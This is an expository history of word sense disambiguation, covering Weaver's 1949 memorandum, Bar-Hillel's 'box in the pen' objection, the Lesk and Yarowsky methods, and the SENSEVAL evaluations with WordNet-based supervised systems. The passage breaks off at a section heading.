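# Word sense disambiguation from Weaver's 1949 memorandum to contextual embeddings

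## Weaver's proposal and Bar-Hillel's objection, 1949 to 1960

Word sense disambiguation (WSD) is the task of deciding which of a word's meanings, or senses, a writer or speaker intends in a given context. For example, "bass" can mean a low sound or a fish. The person or program doing the task usually chooses from a fixed list of senses, called a sense inventory, which in most cases comes from a dictionary. WSD is now a topic in computational linguistics, but it began as one obstacle to machine translation.

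Ide and Véronis's history of the field, *Word Sense Disambiguation* (1998), splits the task into two steps, determining what senses each word has and then assigning each occurrence of the word to one of them. The first step is hard because dictionaries can divide a word's senses differently without either being wrong. Navigli's later survey, *Word Sense Disambiguation* (2009), gives the example of "knife", which can be a kitchen tool or a weapon. The same object can be both, so one dictionary may list two senses where another lists one. Most researchers have taken some dictionary's list as given and worked on the second step. They have also set aside differences in part of speech, such as "play" the noun and "play" the verb, since grammatical analysis can separate those.

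Translators must often resolve ambiguities that a reader could pass over without noticing. The Italian "penna" can mean a feather, a pen or an author, and the French "grille" can mean railings, a gate, a grid or a schedule, among other things, so a translator into English must choose one meaning. Other ambiguities can be kept in translation. Navigli points out that "interest" and its French and Italian equivalents can all refer to either money or pastimes, so a translator between those languages doesn't have to choose.

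### Weaver's slit in the mask

In March 1947 Warren Weaver, a mathematician who directed the natural sciences division of the Rockefeller Foundation, asked Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, whether a computer might translate. Wiener was doubtful because he thought the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague. He also mentioned that Basic English, a simplified English with a small vocabulary, makes a word like "get" cover many meanings. Weaver replied that even if every two-word combination of 2,000 words, such as "get up" or "get over", counted as a single word, the vocabulary would have only four million entries, which a computer could hold.

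Wiener did not take up the idea, so Weaver set it out himself in a twelve-page memorandum in July 1949. MT News International's *Warren Weaver Memorandum, July 1949* (1999) puts the number of recipients at about 30, while one early reader put it at 200. The memorandum started research on machine translation in the United States.

The part of Weaver's *Translation* that matters for WSD is a page and a half headed "Meaning and Context". Weaver imagined someone reading a book through an opaque mask with a hole one word wide. If the word is "fast", the reader cannot tell whether it means "rapid" or "motionless". Weaver said that if the hole also showed N words on either side, the reader could settle the central word's meaning, provided N was large enough. In the extreme case, he argued, the middle word of a book is unambiguous to someone who has read the whole book, as long as it is written well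 enough to communicate at all. The practical question was how small N could be and still give the right meaning in a tolerable fraction of cases.

Weaver thought that researchers could find N, the number of words needed on each side of an ambiguous word to identify its meaning, by counting. He expected N to be zero for an article on a known mathematical subject, where nearly every word has a single meaning, very low in physics or chemistry, and higher elsewhere. He thought N might also vary from word to word, and that looking at the nearest nouns might work better than looking at the nearest words. As an example, he asked whether a machine that looked at five words on each side in a sociology text would have a 95% chance of picking the right meaning in 98 cases out of 100. "Doubtless not", he wrote, but researchers could test such a statement and then choose N to meet whatever standard the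 user set. Elsewhere in the memorandum he called perfect translation almost surely unattainable, but he thought that translation with a stated percentage of error could almost surely be achieved.

Weaver considered extending the method he had suggested to Wiener to a dictionary of all possible phrases 2N+1 words long, each with the meaning of its central word. He ruled this out because the number of phrases was "horrifying". With his own figure of 2,000 words, two words on each side of the central word give 2,000⁵ phrases, or about 3 × 10¹⁶, and five on each side give 2,000¹¹, or about 2 × 10³⁶. Hardly any of these phrases will ever occur in a real text, but nobody can say beforehand which ones will, so a program has to use contexts that it has not encountered in exactly that form. Weaver had no method for this and said only that some reasonable way could probably be found.

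Weaver also wrongly supposed that relatively few nouns, verbs and adjectives are ambiguous. Ide and Véronis collected counts from the 1950s, including two from samples of Russian scientific writing, supposedly the easy case, in which about 30% and 43% of the words had more than one meaning.

### Kaplan measures the context

Within about a year, Abraham Kaplan, a philosopher in Los Angeles, made the first attempt to estimate N. Kaplan did the work for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which issued the report in 1950; a journal reprinted it in 1955. In *An Experimental Study of Ambiguity and Context*, Kaplan (1955) took 140 nouns, verbs and adjectives from sentences in ten books of pure and applied mathematics. Every word had at least three dictionary senses. For each word, Kaplan listed ten senses, mixing the true ones (5.6 on average) with false ones from other dictionary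 entries.

Seven people then marked the senses in which each word might be used. Kaplan called them translators, although they did no translating. Four had considerable mathematical training and three had only a high-school education. Each person saw a word first by itself and later in only one of seven contexts, which ranged from a single neighbouring word to the whole sentence. Kaplan divided the number of senses a reader accepted in context by the number the same reader had accepted for the word alone. A lower ratio meant that the context had ruled out more of the senses.

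| What the reader saw besides the word | Senses left, all readers | Senses left, most accurate readers with an informative context |
|---|---|---|
| One word before | 75% | 40% |
| One word after | 57% | 35% |
| One word on each side | 47% | 33% |
| Two words before | 50% | 39% |
| Two words after | 56% | 42% |
| Two words on each side | 44% | 36% |
| Whole sentence | 47% | 26% |

The study became known for the figures in the left-hand column. Two words on each side helped the average reader as much as the entire sentence did, and Ide and Véronis list several later studies, on Russian, French and other languages, with the same result. On that evidence, N is about 2.

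The right-hand column, however, shows that the more accurate readers got some help from more distant words. It covers only those readers, and only contexts with at least one content word, meaning a word other than "the", "of" and the like. They cut the senses to 36% of the original number with two words on each side and to 26% with the whole sentence, though the groups are small (53 and 60 cases). Kaplan concluded that, under the best conditions, a short context reduces a word from about five and a half senses to one and a half or two.

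Weaver, however, had asked how often the choice of meaning would be correct, whereas Kaplan counted the senses that readers did not cross out. For words in isolation, he could check answers against the dictionary, and his readers scored 75% on average. For words in context he had no answer key, so a reader who crossed out the true sense and kept a false one would have looked just as successful as a reader who did the opposite. The results were also limited because all seven readers were people, who could draw on everything else they knew as well as the two words on each side.

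### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician, came to MIT in 1951 to work on machine translation, an appointment that MT News International traces to Weaver's memorandum. In *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1951) judged that there was not yet a feasible method for a machine to remove ambiguities of meaning. A machine would need either the frequencies of enormous numbers of word sequences, which no linguist had, or a "learning" organ, which engineers had barely begun to build. Bar-Hillel (1953) again argued that a machine would need vast storage, now put at trillions of bits, or programs that learn, or some combination of the two.

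Bar-Hillel estimated that by 1958 machine translation research cost about three million dollars a year worldwide. Several groups still hoped for fully automatic translation as good as a competent human's. That autumn he visited nearly all the main American centres. In his report, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), he told the groups to give up that hope. He gave his reason in an appendix of a few pages, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960).

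The appendix uses a short passage from a children's story, in which Little John looks for his toy box, finally finds it and is very happy. The passage includes the sentence "The box was in the pen." If "pen" is assumed, for simplicity, to have only two senses, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play, anyone who knows English immediately takes it in the second sense. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same, except by some arbitrary rule that would fail on the next example. The two senses of "pen" are unrelated, and Kaplan had left such words out of his study because he expected context to settle them more easily than the rest.

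Bar-Hillel accepted Weaver's claim that enough context fixes the meaning of a word, but only for the intelligent readers an author writes for. Weaver had written that "one" can decide the meaning, but then went on as if "one" could be a computer. Bar-Hillel called this a fallacy and said that almost every later author on machine translation had repeated it.

Bar-Hillel attributed the difference to the reader's knowledge of relative sizes, which the machine lacks. A toy box fits into a playpen but not into a writing pen, so a person who writes this sentence in ordinary circumstances almost certainly means a playpen. He allowed that the story could turn out to be a fairy tale or a dream. The knowledge comes from outside the text, so a program that could store the whole paragraph, or even the whole book, would still lack it, and no dictionary of the time recorded it. Macklovitch (1995) added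 that the reader must also reason about the sizes, from the principle that a thing inside another thing has to be the smaller of the two.

Bar-Hillel reported that his colleagues' first reply was always to suggest giving the machine the necessary knowledge. He answered that this would mean supplying a "universal encyclopedia" along with the dictionary, an idea he dismissed as "utterly chimerical". He argued that the facts a person knows are in a sense infinite, because someone who knows that a room holds exactly eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them all, and no one had seriously proposed a scheme for making a machine draw the right inferences in the circumstances in which a person would.

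A second pair of sentences shows a problem with methods that look only at nearby words. Some groups hoped to use a thesaurus, which sorts words by topic, to choose the writing sense of "pen" when it occurs near "inkstand". For "The pen was in the inkstand", this method correctly gives the French translation "plume". It also gives "plume" for "The inkstand was in the pen", which is wrong because an inkstand fits into an enclosure but not into a writing pen.

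The two sentences contain exactly the same six words, but "pen" has a different meaning in each. A method that ignores word order receives the same input both times, so it must return the same answer and get one sentence wrong, however good its statistics. Accounting for word order helps only in some cases. A rule that "pen" after "in" means the enclosure handles both inkstand sentences and the toy box sentence, but fails on "The ink was in the pen". Fixing the rule requires recording which things fit into which, so the system still needs the encyclopedia.

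### What the argument establishes

Bar-Hillel made one claim about existing programs and another about imaginable ones. The first was safe because no program then running, or even outlined, had information about the sizes of playpens.

The second claim needs much more support than the example of the chairs provides. The example shows that no finite list can hold everything a person knows. But Bar-Hillel himself said that people manage without such a list by making inferences, and he conceded that a machine that made the same inferences was conceivable. He objected that nobody had a serious plan for building one, which is a fact about the state of research in 1960. His wording is accordingly inconsistent. In the body of the report he spoke of an "almost full-fledged demonstration" that the goal was unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether"; in the appendix he called it out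 of the question "for the foreseeable future".

Bar-Hillel also left open the possibility that machines able to learn might translate well. Discussing the group at MIT, he wrote that he did not believe machines unable to learn would ever consistently translate well, and that the group would be driven to study machines that could learn. He expected little from such research in the near future. In *The Future of Machine Translation*, an article for general readers, Bar-Hillel (1962) called speculation about learning machines premature at best, and held that no counterpart of a translator's background knowledge "could conceivably" be available to a computer.

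Bar-Hillel's practical conclusions were more moderate than his title suggests. He had "no idea how often" sentences like the one about the pen occur. They might be rare in some scientific writing, and a whole article might contain none. But he argued that as long as they sometimes occur, anyone who promises the quality of a human translator needs a human post-editor to correct the machine's output for meaning as well as style. He welcomed this conclusion because once people admitted it, they could work on designing a useful partnership between editor and machine.

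Bar-Hillel and Weaver disagreed partly about how accurate a translation had to be. Weaver would have accepted a known rate of error, but Bar-Hillel thought a smooth translation with one sentence in twenty wrong was worse than a rough one, because the reader cannot tell which sentence to distrust. For the same reason, when a machine could not determine the right translation of a word, he wanted it to show the editor the alternatives rather than print the most frequent one.

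Bar-Hillel also warned against extrapolating from early success. By his reckoning, a Russian scientific sentence of twenty words, with an average of two possible English renderings per word, has some tens of thousands of English versions. A program that settles sixteen of the words and leaves four with three renderings each cuts the number to 3⁴, or 81. Its designers may well feel that they are nearly done, but the four remaining words are the ones that the neighbouring words do not settle. Bar-Hillel called this a case of the "80% fallacy", a phrase he took from the linguists Bull, Africa and Teichroew. He argued that the last 20% would take many times the effort of the first 80%, and that a few percent would stay out of reach regardless of effort. He estimated, "rather dogmatically" by his own admission, that the methods of the day left at least five or six words dangerously ambiguous in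 such a sentence.

### "AI-complete"

Ide and Véronis credit Bar-Hillel with laying the groundwork for a 1966 report by ALPAC, a committee advising the US government. Most historians blame that report for the collapse of machine translation research. Work on word senses moved to other fields, including artificial intelligence, where researchers in the 1970s tried to write the missing knowledge into their programs by hand. Researchers in that field later called problems of this sort "AI-complete".

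An early record of the term "AI-complete" is a footnote in *Thinking About Foreign Policy* by Mallery (1988), a political scientist at MIT. Mallery credited the term to Fanya S. Montalvo and explained that it describes a problem as difficult as "making computers as intelligent as people". It imitates "NP-complete", from the mathematical theory of computation. A problem is NP-complete if its solutions are quick to check and if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. The *AI-complete* entry in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, defines the term as "just too hard" and gives computer vision and natural language as examples.

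Mallery was writing about understanding text in general. Ten years later Ide and Véronis reported that WSD "has been described as AI-complete", without saying by whom. They took this to mean that WSD can be solved only after all the difficult problems in artificial intelligence, such as how to represent common sense and encyclopedic knowledge, and they discussed Bar-Hillel's "pen" example next. Navigli repeated the description in 2009 and cited Mallery for it, although Mallery's footnote is not about word senses. Navigli also worded the claim differently from Ide and Véronis. In his abstract he described WSD as at least as hard as the hardest problems in artificial intelligence, and in his introduction as equivalent to the field's central problems, such as passing the Turing test, in which a machine must converse well enough to pass for a human.

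These are three different claims, and none has the kind of proof that makes the mathematical term exact. Proving that a problem is NP-complete requires showing that every problem in NP can be converted into it. Neither survey offers such a conversion for word senses. Ide and Véronis base the label on Bar-Hillel's example. Navigli bases it on practical difficulties, including disagreement over how finely to divide senses and the cost of compiling knowledge by hand.

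## Dictionary overlap and learning from raw text, 1986 to 1995

Bar-Hillel had ruled out giving a machine an encyclopedia, but in the 1970s some researchers in artificial intelligence began writing pieces of one by hand. Wilks's *An Intelligent Analyzer and Understander of English* (1975) described a translation program that defined each word sense by a formula made from 70 basic concepts. The formula for "drink" records that the drinker is preferably animate and the thing drunk preferably liquid. Wilks called the approach "preference semantics". A program that required these conditions would reject a sentence about cars drinking gasoline, which people understand easily. Steven Small, at the University of Maryland, instead wrote a separate program, or "word expert", for each word. In the main example of Small's *Word Expert Parsing* (1979), a deep philosopher throws a peach pit into a deep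 pit. The program for "deep" pauses until the program for the next word has finished, then takes the first "deep" to mean "intellectual" because it describes a person. By 1982 the expert for "throw" was six pages long, and Small and his colleague Charles Rieger thought it should be ten times that size.

In *Using Bilingual Materials to Develop Word Sense Disambiguation Methods* (1992), Gale, Church and Yarowsky quoted that remark to illustrate the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck", the problem that a program needs far more information about words than anyone has time to write down. The three, who worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories, were among those who described WSD as "AI-complete". They chose to "reject the premise" and look for a method that needed less knowledge, rather than conclude that the problem was too hard.

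### The Lesk algorithm

Dictionaries offered one way around the bottleneck, because lexicographers had already written a short definition, or gloss, for every sense, and by the 1980s some dictionaries were available in machine-readable form. Lesk (1986), in *Automatic sense disambiguation using machine readable dictionaries*, proposed choosing the sense whose gloss has the most words in common with the glosses of the neighbouring words. The procedure has four steps:

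1. Take the ambiguous word and its neighbours in a window of about ten words.
2. Look up all the glosses of each word, ignoring function words such as "of" and "the".
3. For each sense of the ambiguous word, count the words that its gloss shares with the neighbours' glosses.
4. Choose the sense with the highest count.

Lesk's example was the phrase "pine cone". With two senses of "pine" and three of "cone", there are six pairs of glosses to compare:

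| | Cone 1: "solid body which narrows to a point" | Cone 2: "something of this shape whether solid or hollow" | Cone 3: "fruit of certain evergreen trees" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pine 1: "kinds of evergreen tree with needle-shaped leaves" | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pine 2: "waste away through sorrow or illness" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shared words are "evergreen" and "tree", if the program treats "tree" and "trees" as the same word, so it chooses the tree for "pine" and the fruit for "cone". A program that also split "needle-shaped" and reduced "shaped" to "shape" would find one match between pine 1 and cone 2. The answer here would be the same, but a single match can change the outcome when counts are this low.

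Lesk reported accuracies of 50 to 70% on short samples of *Pride and Prejudice* and a news story. The test was informal, and he called it very brief.

Véronis and Ide, in *Word Sense Disambiguation with Very Large Neural Networks* (1990), used the *Collins English Dictionary* and Bar-Hillel's word "pen" to show how easily the method fails. When "pen" occurs near "sheep", the method correctly chooses the enclosure, but only because both glosses contain "domestic". It fails when "pen" occurs near "goat", because the gloss for "goat" has "domesticated" instead. When "pen" occurs near "page", seven of the thirteen senses of "pen" tie for the highest count. The method counts only identical words, so it misses the connection between words such as "ink" and "draw" in the gloss for the writing tool and "book" and "print" in the gloss for the sheet of paper.

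Véronis and Ide instead followed longer chains through the dictionary. The gloss for "goat" contains "mammal", the gloss for "mammal" contains "animal", and the gloss for "pen" as an enclosure also contains "animal". They linked each word to its senses and each sense to the words in its gloss, then let activation spread through a network of a few thousand nodes until one sense of each word became the most active. The network chose the right senses of all three nouns in "The young page put the sheep in the pen", but they gave only examples, with no score on a sample of text. The network also ignored syntax, so it could not have distinguished Bar-Hillel's two sentences about the pen and the inkstand.

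The simplified Lesk algorithm, a later version of Lesk's method, compares each gloss with the words of the surrounding text instead of with the neighbours' glosses. In 2004 Florentina Vasilescu, Philippe Langlais and Guy Lapalme compared the two versions on a standard test and found 58% precision for the simplified one and 42% for the original. Both scores partly reflect their program's use of a word's most frequent sense whenever it found no overlap. In 2002 Satanjeev Banerjee and Ted Pedersen extended each sense's gloss with the glosses of related senses in WordNet, a lexical database that records, for instance, that a goat is a kind of mammal. This gave the program more words to match. Neural systems later used glosses too, but without counting shared words.

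Gale and colleagues concluded that dictionaries did not remove the bottleneck. Definitions are too short to mention most of the words that typically occur near a word used in a given sense, and Donald Walker, whom Gale and colleagues cited, estimated that perhaps half the words in a new text had no matching dictionary entry.

### Translations as labels

A program could instead learn from examples which words occur near each sense, but someone would have to label the examples first. Gale and colleagues took up other researchers' suggestion that translators had already done this work. The Canadian parliament publishes its debates, the Hansards, in English and French. The English word "sentence" means a punishment where the French version has "peine", and a grammatical unit where it has "phrase". After a program had matched the English text to the French, each translated occurrence of "sentence"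 was a labelled example.

To classify a new occurrence, their program looked at the 50 words on each side of it and computed a product with one factor for every word w in that window:

score = P(w₁ | sense 1) / P(w₁ | sense 2) × P(w₂ | sense 1) / P(w₂ | sense 2) × …

Here P(w | sense 1) is the probability of finding the word w near the first sense. If the product is greater than 1, the program chooses sense 1. Suppose one context word is four times as likely near the judicial sense, a second is twice as likely near the grammatical sense, and the rest are equally likely near both. The product is 4 × ½ = 2, so the program chooses the judicial sense. The full formula also multiplies by the ratio of the two senses' overall frequencies, but the tests used equal numbers of each sense, so this ratio was 1.

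This method is called naive Bayes, "naive" because it treats the context words as independent of one another and ignores their order. The model had to estimate about 200,000 probabilities from only some 12,000 words of training text. A word that never appeared near one sense in that text would get a probability of zero for that sense and make the whole product zero. Gale and colleagues avoided this by mixing in each word's frequency in the entire corpus, or collection of text.

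Gale and colleagues tested six nouns ("duty", "drug", "land", "language", "position" and "sentence"), with 60 training examples and 90 test examples of each sense, and averaged 90% correct. A window of six words on each side gave 86%. Kaplan's readers had needed only about two words on each side, so most earlier programs had used similarly narrow windows. Gale and colleagues argued that the task is harder for a program than for a person, so a program should use any context that helps. Weaver's N, the number of words needed on each side, therefore depends on whether a person or a program is reading. They also found that even ten words taken from 10,000 words away gave better results than chance, though nearer words made nearly all of that information redundant.

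When the team deliberately mislabelled 10% of the training examples, the program's error rate rose only from 10% to 12%. They noted that this tolerance for bad labels might allow "bootstrapping", in which a program labels its own training data.

The team was surprised at how few words had both distinct French translations and at least 150 examples of each sense. Words like "interest" stay ambiguous in French, so the translation could not label them, and "bank" was no use because the riverside kind hardly ever came up in parliament. The team warned that other factors could easily outweigh the 90% figure in a practical system. In a journal article on the same work, *A Method for Disambiguating Word Senses in a Large Corpus* (Gale, Church and Yarowsky, 1992), they reported 92% for two very distinct senses of a noun and said they had designed the method for senses associated with different topics.

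### One sense per discourse, one sense per collocation

While finishing this work, the team noticed that a word rarely changes its sense within a single article. Gale, Church and Yarowsky (1992), in *One Sense Per Discourse*, tested this with nine ambiguous nouns, including "antenna", "drum" and "hull". Five judges read pairs of passages containing the same noun and decided whether it had the same sense in both. Of 54 pairs taken from the same encyclopedia article, the majority judged that 51 (94%) matched. The judges did not know which pairs came from the same article, but three of the five were Gale, Church and Yarowsky. Gale then checked the same words in the Brown Corpus, a more varied collection of American English, and found 102 matches in 106 pairs.

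The team reached the paper's headline figure of 98%, which is higher than either result, by assuming that 60% of words have only one sense and so always match (0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 94% ≈ 98%). For ambiguous words, the ones that matter for WSD, the evidence supports 94 to 96%.

Yarowsky (1993), in *One Sense Per Collocation*, found a similar regularity in a word's immediate context. A collocation here is any pair of words in a defined relationship, such as an adjective and the noun it modifies, or two adjacent words. For ambiguities with two possible answers, a given collocation indicated the same answer 90 to 99% of the time, depending on its type. Many of the ambiguities were artificial, including pairs of words that sound alike, such as "aid" and "aide", and invented words that merged two real ones, because their correct answers are known without labelling.

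Nearby words were reliable clues even when they were rare. A neighbouring content word seen only once in the training data indicated the right sense more than 92% of the time, whereas a word seen once at a distance of 30 words was only 3% better than chance. But nearby clues were often missing. The content word immediately to the right was 97% reliable, but in 57% of cases that position held no content word, and in another 14% the word was not in the training data.

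To combine clues, Yarowsky used a decision list, which ranks every clue by the size of

log( P(sense A | clue) / P(sense B | clue) )

and classifies each new case by the highest-ranked clue present, ignoring all the others. For example, "foreign" came just before "aid" 718 times in Yarowsky's data and just before "aide" once. The ratio is 718 to 1, and its natural logarithm is about 6.6. (The single exception turned out to be a misspelling in a news report about "foreign aide" to Iraq.) A clue seen ten times with one word and never with the other would have an infinite score if the program took the zero literally. Yarowsky estimated from separate data that such a clue would really point the wrong way about 2% of the time, which gives log(0.98/0.02), or about 3.9, so it ranks below "foreign".

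Unlike naive Bayes, the decision list can use word order. It can treat "pesticide plant" and "plant pesticide" as clues for different senses of "plant". It also avoids counting related clues twice, because it never adds clues together.

### Yarowsky's bootstrapping

*Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (Yarowsky, 1995) combined the two regularities in a program that needs almost no labelled examples. Yarowsky illustrated it with the word "plant", which occurred 7,538 times in his corpus and could mean either a living thing or a factory.

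The program starts from one word typical of each sense, called a seed. For "plant", Yarowsky chose "life" and "manufacturing". The program labels every occurrence of "plant" near "life" as "living", which gives 82 examples, and every occurrence near "manufacturing" as "factory", which gives 106. These are about 2.5% of all occurrences, and the other 7,350 have no label.

The program then builds a decision list from the 188 labelled examples. The seeds score highest, at 8.10 for "plant life" and 7.58 for "manufacturing plant", but the list also contains new clues. "Animal" scores 6.27 for the living sense, because the examples contain many phrases like "plant and animal life", and "equipment" scores 4.70 for the factory sense. Next the program applies the list to all 7,538 occurrences and labels those it can classify with confidence above a threshold. A sentence that mentions animals but not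 life now gets a label, and its other words can become clues. The program builds a new list from the enlarged set and repeats the process until the labels stop changing.

The one-sense-per-discourse rule helps the program label more occurrences and correct errors. In one document, the program had labelled two occurrences of "plant" as living, so it extended the label to a third, in a passage about bacterial and plant cells, where it had found no clue. It could then learn that "cell" indicates the living sense. In another document, it had labelled three occurrences as living and one, in a phrase about "plant parts", as a factory, so it changed the fourth to living. Strong local evidence can override the rule.

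A program that learns from its own output can compound its mistakes. Yarowsky's program therefore rechecks its labels on each round and returns an example to the unlabelled pool if confidence in its label drops below the threshold. To correct errors that remain, the program occasionally widens the context window and varies the threshold at random. By the end, the seeds were no longer at the top of the list for "plant". "Plant growth" had the highest score, 10.12, followed by "car", which indicated the factory sense, at 9.68. The score for "plant species" had risen from 3.52 to 9.02.

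Yarowsky tested the method on twelve words in a 460-million-word corpus and compared it with the same kind of decision list trained on hand-labelled examples.

| Method | Average accuracy, 12 words |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the commoner sense | 63.9% |
| Decision list trained on hand-labelled examples | 96.1% |
| Bootstrapping from two seed words | 90.6% |
| Bootstrapping from words in dictionary definitions | 94.8% |
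| Bootstrapping from clues that a person picked from a list | 95.5% |
| Dictionary seeds, with one sense per discourse applied every round | 96.5% |

The last figure is slightly higher than that of the hand-trained system, but that system did not use one sense per discourse. Without it, the best bootstrapped version scored 95.5%, against 96.1% for the hand-trained system. This is close, given that a person took only about two minutes per word to pick the clues. The choice of seeds can greatly affect accuracy. For "sake", meaning either benefit or the Japanese drink, two seed words gave 59.6%, below the 82.8% from always choosing the more common sense. Seeds from the dictionary definitions raised accuracy to 95.8%.

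Yarowsky called the method unsupervised, though someone still has to decide that "plant" has two senses and supply a clue word for each. But those few words replaced thousands of labels. In 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics gave the paper its Test-of-Time Award.

### From chosen words to whole texts

Accuracies above 95% might have made WSD seem nearly solved. Gale and colleagues had already suggested that it was perhaps easier than people had thought. They had labelled every occurrence of 97 words in an encyclopedia, and 67 of the words had only one sense there.

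But these results depended on which distinctions the researchers counted as different senses. Yarowsky said in 1993 that he was studying only the broadest divisions in a dictionary entry, meanings that another language would typically express with different words. The factory and living-organism senses of "plant" belong to different topics, so they have different neighbouring words and seldom appear in the same article. Closely related senses lack both advantages. "Knife" can appear near "sharp" and "blade" whether it means a tool or a weapon, and a single crime report may use both senses. When David Martínez and Eneko Agirre tested one sense per collocation on finer distinctions in 2000, they got weaker results.

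The test words were also unrepresentative in other ways. Eleven of Yarowsky's twelve were nouns, and in his 1993 experiments distant context had helped much less with verbs and adjectives. Verbs can also have many uses. An early paper on word experts, for example, listed almost sixty for "take". Each of the twelve words had its own decision list, learned from an average of 3,936 occurrences. Labelling a whole text would require a list for every ambiguous word in it, including words with senses too rare to provide enough examples.

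## WordNet, shared tests and stalled scores, 1998 to 2017

Lesk tried his method on passages from a novel and a news story, and Yarowsky tried his on twelve words, so their scores do not show which method was better. Researchers in the early 1990s also usually marked their own programs' answers, according to Ahlswede and Lorand's *Word Sense Disambiguation by Human Subjects*. When Ahlswede asked seven friends and colleagues to label the same test items, any two of them agreed only 66% of the time on average, with a range of 31% to 88%. The items were dictionary definitions, many for obscure words, which made the job harder than usual. Even so, the disagreement showed that a program's score could depend on who marked it.

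After a workshop in Washington in April 1997, researchers set up SENSEVAL, a series of public tests. The organisers prepared texts and an answer key, and each team had a short time to run its program on the texts without seeing the key. Adam Kilgarriff, a computational linguist at the University of Brighton, coordinated the first round. His paper *SENSEVAL*, which set out the plan for that round, describes a split between two camps at the workshop. The computer scientists wanted to treat a dictionary's senses as fixed data. The humanists, who had experience of writing dictionaries, replied that dictionaries explain words to people and seldom draw sharp lines between senses. They argued that if annotators could not agree on the answers, the gold standard would be "fool's gold".

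### SENSEVAL-1

A test can take one of two forms. In a lexical sample task, the organisers choose some words and collect many occurrences of each. In an all-words task, programs must label every noun, verb, adjective and adverb in a running text. SENSEVAL-1, held in the summer of 1998, used a lexical sample because it saved annotators time. They spend most of their effort understanding a word's dictionary entry, and in a lexical sample they can label hundreds of occurrences after one careful reading. Many programs also needed labelled examples of each word, so they could not have attempted a whole text.

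The organisers chose 35 English words, both common and rare, with many senses or few. The senses came from HECTOR, a database that Oxford University Press and the computer company Digital had built by writing dictionary entries while labelling a 17-million-word corpus. Kilgarriff and Rosenzweig (2000) explained in *English SENSEVAL* that HECTOR was attractive mainly because it already had labels, and nobody knew at first whether there would be money for new ones. No WSD team had used HECTOR before, so none had a head start, and its full entries with many examples made annotators more likely to agree.

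Professional lexicographers labelled the 8,448 test items afresh, and another lexicographer settled disagreements. The organisers then repeated the procedure with new people for four of the words, and the two answer keys matched on 95% of items. Because this figure comes from comparing finished keys, it is higher than the agreement to expect between two people working alone.

Seventeen systems took part. The best, which were trained on labelled examples, scored 75 to 80% overall, with more than 80% on nouns and about 70% on verbs. Most systems did worse than the organisers' baseline, a version of Lesk's word-overlap method that counted matches with both the definitions and the plentiful example sentences in the HECTOR dictionary. For comparison with trained systems, the organisers also added the labelled training sentences to the baseline.

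### WordNet, SemCor and the all-words tests

HECTOR covered only part of the vocabulary, so an all-words test needed another sense inventory. In 2001, SENSEVAL-2 switched to WordNet, a free database of English begun at Princeton University in the 1980s. WordNet groups words into sets of synonyms called synsets, each with a gloss and often an example. A word has one sense for each synset it belongs to. "Car" shares one synset with "automobile" and belongs to others for the carriage of a train and the cabin of a lift. Links between synsets record relations such as "is a kind of" and "is a part of". Version 3.0, from 2006, has 117,659 synsets.

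The Princeton group also produced SemCor, a collection of 352 texts, mostly from the Brown Corpus, in which people labelled words with their WordNet senses. It contains about 226,000 labels and became the standard training data for WSD. Researchers also use it for the most-frequent-sense baseline, which ignores context and always chooses the sense with the most labels in SemCor. WordNet orders senses using labelled text, so always choosing the first sense gives nearly the same result.

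Programs may leave difficult words unanswered, so SENSEVAL used two measures. Precision is the share of a program's answers that are right, and recall is the share of all test items that it gets right. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One system in the SENSEVAL-2 all-words test had a precision of 74.8%, higher than the winner's. But it answered fewer than half the items, so its recall was 35.7% and its F1 about 48%. When a system answers every item, precision, recall and F1 all equal accuracy.

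The winner of that test scored 69.0% on three *Wall Street Journal* articles totaling about 5,000 words. *English Tasks*, by Palmer, Fellbaum and colleagues, reports that choosing WordNet's first sense each time would have scored about 57%, and that only three of the 21 systems entered on time clearly beat that. The general guidelines for SENSEVAL-2 set a goal of at least 90% agreement between annotators, according to Edmonds and Cotton's paper *SENSEVAL-2*. The best agreement figures for verbs were in the 70s.

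In 2004 the SENSEVAL-3 all-words test used two newspaper articles and a piece of fiction. *The English All-Words Task* (Snyder and Palmer, 2004) reported a best score of 65.2% among 26 systems. Two teams calculated the first-sense baseline, and their results, 60.9% and 62.4%, differed because they handled hyphenated words and phrases differently. The best system beat the baseline by only three or four points. Annotators agreed on 72.5% of items. The best score was lower than in 2001, but the texts and the version of WordNet had changed, so this does not show that programs had become worse. Snyder and Palmer wrote that the best systems seemed unable to get past 65 to 70%.

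### How a supervised system worked

By then the best all-words systems were all supervised, meaning that they learned from hand-labelled examples. A well-known later one is IMS, which Zhong and Ng (2010), in *It Makes Sense*, released as free software so that researchers outside the field could use it. IMS trains a separate classifier for each word. For every labelled occurrence of, say, "state", it records three kinds of clue, or feature:

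- the surrounding words, in any order, from the same sentence and the ones next to it;
- the parts of speech of "state" and of the three words on each side;
- collocations, here meaning the particular words at fixed positions close by, such as "government" immediately after "state".

Each possible feature becomes one entry in a long list of numbers, x, which is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The classifier, a support vector machine, learns a weight w for each feature and sense, and calculates

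score(sense) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

where b is a constant for that sense. It chooses the sense with the highest score. Training sets the weights so that, as far as possible, examples of one sense score well above the dividing line and examples of the others well below it. Yarowsky's decision list used only the strongest clue, whereas this sum lets several weak clues outweigh a strong one.

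The collocations matter because the best clue is often next to the word. One test sentence, from a discussion of seemingly irrational voters, contains the phrase "federal and state government levels". UKB, a program that looks for connections between the words of a text in WordNet's network, gave every word in the sentence equal weight. It chose the sense of "state" that means the way something is, probably because of words like "irrational" and "explanation". A classifier with a feature for "government" in the next position has a much better clue. Collocations also preserve word order, so IMS would receive different input for Bar-Hillel's two sentences about the pen and the inkstand. It would still need labelled examples of "pen" to learn which sense each pattern indicates.

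### Why scores stalled

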